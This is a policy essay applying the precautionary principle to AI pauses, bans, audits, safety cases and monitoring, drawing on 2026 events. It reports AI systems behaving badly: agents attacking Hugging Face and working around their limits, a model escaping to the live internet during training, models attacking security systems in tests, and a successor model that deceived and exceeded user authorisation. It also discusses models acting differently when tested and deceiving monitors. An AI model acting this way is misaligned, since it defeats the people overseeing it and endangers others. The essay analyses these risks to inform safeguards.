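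There is a precedent for AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't want, and some measurement of AI speeding up its own development. But the last step, from a system nobody controls to the death of billions, still rests on reasoning. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that is a forecast, and the damage would be far below the harm condition. The evidence that the Atlantic currents could shut down was stronger on this point, because scientists had models of the whole process and a precedent for the outcome. The AI threat probably meets a condition that requires a plausible mechanism, but it would fail one that requires a tested model.

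In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. If so, the principle should target careless development rather than AI as such. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. That is a real gap under a low knowledge condition, because once there is a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, a developer has to give some reason to think that their safeguards would block it.

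None of this yet supports a halt in particular. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to regulate, and a significant restriction can satisfy the version above.

### One company stops

The usual objection to a relatively careful company permanently stopping development is that it would cede the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

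The objection is hard to dismiss for lack of evidence. If there is a plausible mechanism by which the careful company's AI could cause a catastrophe, there is one for its rivals' AI too. A stricter knowledge condition would therefore exclude both dangers.

However, the rivals would build AI anyway, so the halt leads to a catastrophe only if the company's departure makes one more likely. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a reason to think it would. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's example draws others into racing for superintelligence too.

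A company's departure could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, and there is a plausible mechanism for each. Under the version above, that is enough for the lone halt to fail the consistency test. Continued development fails it too, so precaution can't settle whether the company should stop. The company might still stop for a different reason, such as the belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent others from doing it.

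Anthropic's February policy makes sense for a company that is well ahead, since it can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken. But at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted the policy, at most one would ever pause, and none would in a close race, which is presumably when haste is most dangerous.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a way around this, in which developers coordinate a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies may not be able to arrange this alone. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

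Short pauses are much easier to justify, and there were several in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reported that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. There is no sign that any of these pauses let a less careful developer take the lead, but they were probably too short to test that worry properly.

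On November 30 Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days for a future law. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After the announcement, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

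In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation, as under the voluntary measure, would then add at most 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would add at most 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter because researchers could keep using the older models while they waited. The law might therefore achieve roughly what Amodei wants, but the voluntary measure falls well short of it.

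### A verified agreement among states

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A halt that included every relevant country would largely address the first reason, but not the other two. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would notice that safe development had become impossible.

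In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. These steps fall short of a halt, but they would make one possible later. Preparing to verify an agreement easily passes the consistency test, since it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe.

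The politics are less encouraging. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is progress but far short of inspecting each other's data centers.

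If China did not join a halt, democracies could still halt for as long as their lead lasted. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. The objection that a halt would cede the lead then depends on how many months ahead democracies are, and Mowshowitz thinks they are further ahead than Amodei does.

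The chip restrictions that protect this lead also make an agreement harder to reach. Global Times complained about such "technological barriers". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced economies have designed without them.

An agreement creates its own dangers. Those Bostrom lists include secret cheating and conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale after joining the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of verification, but neither that nor many later disputes over arms control led to war. An agreement that relies on inspections can plausibly pass the test. One that states enforce by threatening to attack each other's data centers probably can't, because the evidence that wars between great powers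 kill millions is far better than the evidence that AI will.

AI might be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Druzin and colleagues point out that AI is code, that anyone with enough computing power can run it, and that the barriers are falling fast. They offer this as a reason to take the risk seriously, but it is also a reason to expect that a longer halt would need more intrusive inspections.

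Another danger on Bostrom's list is a sudden jump when development resumes. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a three-year halt, companies could train a model with eight times as much as before, and nobody would have had the chance to adapt to the models in between. States could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to raise a limit on computing power in steps. They could also restrict chip production during the halt, but this would require more control over industry. An agreement with no plan for ending the halt would be much less likely to pass the test.

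The case for a halt also depends on what people would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the risks of those models was like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for safety research. Bostrom's modeling also favors a late pause over an early one. He assumes that safety research advances fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board), when they can study the system itself. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

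The advice to pause after reaching AGI depends on the main danger starting at deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, so their developer had not yet decided they were ready for such work outside testing. If more capable agents could do catastrophic damage during training or testing, that pause might come too late.

### A prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke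 and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement had drawn over 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety reported on it (*AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

McGinnis wants a scientific consensus that AI is dangerous before governments regulate it, whereas the statement's signatories want a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. As long as scientists disagree, his standard rules out regulation and theirs rules out building superintelligence.

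Druzin and colleagues would go further than the signatories in one respect. They find it logical to place the burden of proof on developers, who have most of the information, and to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. They acknowledge that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer a reversed burden of proof from a precautionary approach. Requiring full understanding would also keep most existing AI products off the market, since nobody fully understands how they work.

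Steel's meta-precautionary principle doesn't obviously exclude the signatories' rule, because scientific disagreement would prolong a precaution rather than delay one. But superintelligence might itself be a precaution. Bostrom suggests that it could help people counter new biological weapons and avoid wars. If he is right, a ban that lasts until scientists agree would let uncertainty postpone action against those threats. Supporters of the ban can reply that it covers only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says that AI tools could still help solve the most pressing problems, and detecting a new virus may not require a machine that surpasses humans at everything.

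Enforcement is a bigger problem. Bostrom warns that governments might build a strong control apparatus, which could make the future more totalitarian. They might also exempt national security and so move AI development into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A ban could plausibly concentrate power in these ways, and states have used surveillance to entrench themselves before.

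Development could concentrate power too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei's own fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI to watch everyone. A ban enforced by inspecting a few hundred large data centers would probably help a would-be dictator less than the AI it prevented, but one that required governments to monitor every home computer might help more. The kind of ban needed depends on the state of the technology, so a prohibition could pass the consistency test today and fail it in 15 years if a consumer's computer could by then run a dangerous system.

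A ban in a single country would face the same objection as a halt by a single company, although a country with a large lead could halt for longer without falling behind. At the end of 2026, no such ban looks likely in the United States. Amodei's proposed law would limit the pace of development without prohibiting superintelligence, and even that faces obstacles. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, legislation on AI development may have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could still veto it.

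### Does a lost benefit count as a harm?

Every kind of halt faces the objection that people would die while waiting for the benefits of advanced AI. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, the average person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

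(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would still be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom's models include the option to wait while safety research reduces the risk, waiting is often the best choice. The best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high or if people discount the distant future. If the risk is extreme and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short halt.

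Two choices determine whether these deaths can make a halt fail the consistency test, and one is the harm condition. Steel called climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, and one year's 62 million deaths would meet that standard. But they would not amount to the large part of humanity that the version above requires.

The other choice is whether failing to provide a benefit counts as causing harm. Someone who wants a halt can't easily avoid this choice by dismissing the benefits as speculative, because the idea that superintelligence could kill everyone depends on its being far more capable than any human scientist. A system that capable could presumably also cure diseases if it acted in people's interests.

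On the other hand, counting every lost benefit as a harm would make the principle useless. By the same reasoning, a government that declined to double its medical research budget would be causing a catastrophe. A more sensible rule distinguishes between taking away something people already rely on, such as an existing medicine, and failing to provide something nobody has invented. On this rule, the deaths don't count as a catastrophe caused by the halt. They are still a reason to choose the shortest adequate halt, because under Steel's efficiency requirement, the better of two adequate precautions is the one with smaller drawbacks.

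A permanent ban may be different because Druzin and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. On that definition, never building superintelligence could itself be an existential catastrophe if it meant that people could never cure aging or make other advances of that size. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent, so anyone who combines this definition with a low knowledge condition needs a realistic way to end the prohibition. The signatories do provide conditions for ending it, but nobody knows whether scientists would ever agree that they had been met.

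In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that appears to be his own says that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Introducing the paper on the same forum, he explains that he had planned to ask which timing would minimize existential risk, but left this out because of length. Counting future generations could make a large difference, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few years would do them little harm. Another online reply points out that governments rarely give much weight to people in future millennia. This is true, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so.

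### Where the verdict flips

A skeptic might insist that even a careful agreement could plausibly lead to war. The if-then rule would then exclude both the agreement and unrestricted development, so a planner would have to compare the total chance of catastrophe under each option, as the lexical rule does. The probabilities below are invented. The planner can add them because the example assumes that at most one catastrophe happens.

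| | AI catastrophe | Great war or lasting dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| One careful company stops for good | 11% | 2% | 13% |
| Verified three-year agreement | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Open-ended prohibition | 3% | 7% | 10% |

With these numbers, the planner should choose the agreement. Each comparison depends on an assumption that someone could reasonably reject:

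- *The lone company.* The table assumes that losing a careful company adds two points of risk and that a slightly slower race removes one. If the slower race removed more than two points, stopping would be safer than continuing.
- *The agreement.* The chance of an AI catastrophe is 3% if everyone complies and 15% if someone cheats, because a secret program would be less careful. The table assumes a one-in-six chance of cheating. If that chance were above 50%, no halt would be safer.
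- *The prohibition.* It is safer than no halt as long as the risk of war or dictatorship stays below 9%. To be safer than the agreement, it would have to bring that risk below 5%.

The verdict also depends on how dangerous AI is. The agreement halves the chance of an AI catastrophe but adds one percentage point of other risk. If the chance of catastrophe without a halt were below 2% instead of 10%, the agreement would add more risk than it removed. Someone who finds the argument that AI could cause extinction far-fetched can therefore oppose even a well-designed agreement on precautionary grounds.

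Under the lexical rule, the people who would die during the three years don't count, because the options differ in their chance of catastrophe. A planner who wants to count them can instead ask how likely an average person is to live to see superintelligence arrive safely. If we assume for simplicity that every catastrophe kills everyone and that superintelligence otherwise ends ordinary deaths at once, that chance is 88% without a halt.

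With the agreement, the answer depends on how many people die during the halt. Bostrom's models use a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. At that rate, about 7% of people would die during the halt, and the chance of a good outcome would fall to 85%. But about 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population, since most people are young and will die much later. At this lower rate, a little over 2% would die during the halt, and the chance of a good outcome would rise to 90%. His assumption therefore seems to overstate deaths during a short halt by a factor of about three, which is enough to reverse the answer in this example.

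## AI measures short of a halt

Most governments and AI companies have chosen measures much milder than a halt. These measures are unlikely to start a war or entrench a dictator, but many of them also deal with smaller dangers than extinction, such as cyberattacks. They therefore need a version of the principle with a lower harm condition:

> If there is serious evidence that an AI system could kill thousands of people or cause comparable damage, by itself or when used by an attacker, its developer must reduce that danger before going further.

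Lowering the harm condition also makes the consistency test harder to pass. A side effect that kills 5,000 people counts against a measure that relies on the lower condition, though it wouldn't have counted against a halt, because the version of the principle used for a halt covered only harm to a large part of humanity.

### Acting before the proof arrives

Developers can apply such a version of the principle by deciding in advance which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

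A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model.

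A rule that required confirmation would have brought in the safeguards 25 days later, and the delay could easily have been longer. Astra scored 100% on a test of developing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Under a rule that requires proof, a company could treat every doubt of this kind as a reason to wait, and it might have a more capable model by the time it had settled them all. Under Steel's meta-precautionary principle, regulators should avoid such rules. OpenAI's trigger doesn't have this defect, because doubt about Astra's abilities was enough to bring in the safeguards.

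Taken literally, however, "cannot rule out" is as weak as the knowledge condition in Manson's catastrophe principle. Nobody can rule out that pausing work on Astra will leave some hospital open to an attack that the model could have helped prevent. The trigger is defensible because OpenAI applied it to a specific capability after strong test results and expert assessments. A regulator who uses the phrase should adopt those conditions too. She should also require the tests, since a company that never tests its models would have no results that could activate the trigger.

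The 2025 framework has its own gap. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is, among other things, plausible, severe and measurable, and the requirement of measurability lets scientific uncertainty postpone safeguards. Long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards didn't meet the criteria, so OpenAI listed them for further research. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked around the limits on them. OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem, because its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that goes beyond the existing framework.

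According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in December OpenAI's leaders suggested common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a capability limit. They favor basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If regulators relied mainly on perplexity, a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a limit.

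### Limiting who can use a model

OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic similarly limited access to its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in June.

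Restricted release addresses misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent a model from attacking someone during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It therefore can't replace security inside the company.

The restriction's most serious side effect is that defenders may lose a tool they need. During the V8 test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. A hospital's security team could use the same ability to find weaknesses in its own network. If criminals got a comparable model elsewhere first, the restriction would have left the hospital less prepared. A large attack on hospitals could plausibly kill thousands of people.

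Still, the alternative is to give the tool to attackers and defenders on the same day. An attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to find many, write fixes and persuade people to install them. Giving defenders access first therefore probably makes such an attack less likely. A restriction that excluded defenders indefinitely would be much harder to justify. The order of access also matters, because a small water company may need help more urgently than a large bank.

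A less restrictive option would be to release everything and rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, but refusals alone are too weak for abilities this dangerous.

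### Auditors and resident evaluators

Independent audits are meant to reveal when a company fails to follow its own safety rules. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US law to require such audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a handful of models exceed that computing threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

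The audit requirement depends on a developer's size, so nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous before audits begin. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, but not until January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

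Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees the audits as a shift from describing safety procedures to showing that they work as intended. That would be valuable, but the auditor mainly checks whether developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily.

The penalties are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

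The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission's orders have to satisfy the European proportionality test, but if a company challenges one, judges will probably give officials a lot of discretion, as they did when pesticide makers brought challenges.

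The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, carries no penalties. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

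The accord sets a better test than the Illinois law because its auditor has to assess whether the safeguards are working, not just whether the company complied with its framework. But a company can choose a lenient auditor or ignore the findings. According to the accord, turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, and some legislators have begun to do so. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a federal law under which the government would license and oversee the auditors.

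A yearly audit or a test just before release would not reliably catch dangers that appear while a company is developing a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Outside evaluators working inside a company could see such problems as they arose. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

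Resident evaluators create a security risk because they give more people and computers access to a dangerous model. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk in August, when it promised to recommend security controls to outside organizations that test its models. The risk seems manageable if the evaluators work on the company's secured systems. Their independence is harder to protect, since the company controls what they see and may decide whether to invite them back.

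One less burdensome alternative is to let officials examine models shortly before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June requesting a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to test a finished model but not to see what happened during training. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that the government could run the assessments itself. Because there are only about five leading developers, this might be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors.

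### A written argument before training continues

Safety cases require more of a developer than audits do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

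OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The company wrote that it should need structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that several senior managers would review the safety argument and each could veto the training. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the training would pause automatically.

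Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track whether models recognize that they are being tested. They should prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well but is less useful for monitoring.

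Like a ban that lasts until safety is shown, this measure satisfies the meta-precautionary principle, but it is hard to decide how good the argument has to be. OpenAI admits that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A company that insisted on that standard might never be able to continue training. The requirement would then amount to a halt by one company, with the same risk of helping less careful rivals. But if the company accepts almost any argument, the requirement adds paperwork without making AI safer.

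A company may be unable to show that a model has no dangerous tendencies but still have good reasons for thinking it can't escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find the weaknesses first. These measures give reviewers something specific to examine, although an incident in September showed that such defenses can still fail.

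By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. This extended the September guidelines, which had covered only training. Most of the people who review the safety cases still work for the company, although a committee of the board that controls OpenAI oversees the process.

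Common standards would make a demanding requirement easier to justify, because rivals would have to meet it too. OpenAI's December proposal has this advantage, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### The five measures compared

The table assumes that governments or companies carry out each measure roughly as described above.

| Measure | Threat addressed | Evidence that triggers it | Serious side effect | Known cost | Cheaper alternative | Consistency test |
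|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Companies that don't follow their safety rules | None about danger; in Illinois, size of developer and model | False assurance | No public figure | Possibly assessment by the government | Passes unless audits replace stronger measures |
| Evaluators inside companies | Dangers that appear during development | None | More ways for a dangerous model to leak | No public figure | A month of government access before release | Passes with good security |
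| Safeguards at capability thresholds | Attacks by users or by the model | Test results that leave Critical capability open | Delays to safety research | About 20% of monitored computing, plus research delays | The same safeguards after confirmation | Passes |
| Restricted release | Attacks by users | A High or Critical rating, or similar evidence | Less protection for defenders | Blocked legitimate work | Refusals and filters alone | Passes if defenders get early access |
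| Safety cases before training continues | Unsafe behavior or escape during training | None; every advanced training run needs one | Rivals gain if the standard is unattainable | Slower releases | Monitoring with automatic pauses | Passes with an attainable or shared standard |

A measure that needs no evidence of danger about the particular company, such as an audit, still has to satisfy the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it. The evidence that satisfies it concerns the most capable models as a class, so regulators don't have to make the case again for each company.

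### When the cheapest measure is too weak

A critic could object that mild measures pass the consistency test only because they do so little. A voluntary audit is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but may not prevent one. If Steel's efficiency requirement means the regulator should prefer the cheapest measure that passes, she will choose a useless one.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a severe attack within a year, and a regulator has three options. The numbers are invented.

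| | Remaining chance of an attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 9% | $5 million |
| Monitoring | 3% | $100 million |
| Monitoring and restricted release | 0.8% | $250 million |

None of the three measures has serious side effects. The version of the precautionary principle at the start of this section requires developers to reduce the danger. The audit does that, and it is preferable because it costs the least.

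Steel can reply that the audit, like a tax of a few cents, would probably fail a version of the principle that required a *significant* reduction. But monitoring cuts the risk from 10% to 3%, and it isn't clear whether that is significant enough. The regulator can settle this only by saying how much risk she will accept. If she accepts at most 1%, she has to combine monitoring with restricted release.

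The critic is therefore right that efficiency presupposes adequacy, which Birch treats as a separate test. Steel can include this test because his method for choosing a version of the precautionary principle starts with a safety target. The AI version should then require developers to reduce the danger *to an acceptable level*, and regulators should compare costs only among measures that achieve this.

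In the Astra case, OpenAI set the target, ran most of the tests it reported and then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That judgment may have been right, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching it. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the company could accept more risk than it would have a year earlier. Outside evaluators would help, but only if someone other than the company also had a say in the target.

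A measure that is inadequate alone can still be useful as part of a package. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. A report doesn't undo the incident, but it may give officials time to warn other companies with the same weakness. A regulator should ask whether the whole package is adequate, and then whether removing any part would save money without making it inadequate. She should be careful about assuming that separate layers fail independently, because a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive another that works the same way.

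Sometimes no package of mild measures will reach the target, and the regulator has to consider a halt. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient. If no measure is both adequate and consistent, the regulator can lower the target or compare the total danger under each option, but she shouldn't pretend that the cheapest remaining measure is enough.

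### When a mild measure does harm

A different objection is that even mild measures can be harmful, most obviously through their costs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't charge customers for this and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the monitoring would add about 10% to the total computing it uses to run models.

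OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements. In August many tasks involving Astra were still waiting for a secure environment. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests the precautions had delayed some of the research meant to make models safer.

These drawbacks are real, but they count against a measure in the consistency test only if they could plausibly lead to severe harm. A delay of a few weeks in safety research probably wouldn't, particularly if the riskier research is delayed too. The drawbacks could matter more if they affected only careful companies, which then fell behind. This objection is weaker here than against a halt by one company, because a developer with 20% higher costs for some of its work can still compete. A law that applies to every large developer mostly removes the problem. The Illinois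 revenue threshold also spares small companies the cost of audits.

False assurance is a more serious worry because it can turn a useful measure into a harmful one. Suppose a government plans to require thorough testing that would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 4%, but drops the plan after companies show it clean audit reports. If the audits reduce the chance only to 9%, an attack is more than twice as likely as it would have been with the testing.

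Whether this happens depends on what the audits replace. In the United States they replace little, because the White House Accord is voluntary and the June order includes only a request for early access. Weak audits there are probably better than none, unless legislators treat them as a reason to stop legislating. The danger would be greater in Europe if the Commission accepted company audits instead of using its power to evaluate models itself.

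Audit reports would mislead fewer people if they listed what the auditor had not examined, and if a serious incident automatically reopened them. Tests of one model can also give false confidence about the next. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Within a month it withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests and more likely to go beyond what users had authorized, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

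### Evidence that the measures reduce risk

The best evidence concerns monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI extended when it thought Astra might be Critical. On September 20, a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting an error in the system that translates internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system and found the system would have raised the alarm long before the breach.

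The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had designed the new system with the July attack in mind. But the monitors detected the escape only after it had happened, so whether they prevent harm depends on how fast people can respond. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The September stop in training and evaluation lasted 11 days, according to the same article.

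Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's training has made its models better behaved. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. If there were 100 such tests, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is a lot for a model that companies run millions of times. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and under the safety-case guidelines developers should watch for this.

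The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal testing can change what a company does, but it can't show that an attack would otherwise have happened. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. When a model's release is restricted and no attacks follow, it is hard to tell whether the restriction prevented them, other safeguards did, or nobody tried.

Audits under the Illinois law haven't started, so there is no record of what they find or change. Safety cases have a longer history in other industries, but it isn't clear how much of that experience applies to systems whose abilities can change unexpectedly during training. Most of the results for AI so far come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The tests would be more convincing if outside evaluators designed traps the company hasn't seen and published the number of attempts along with the failures.
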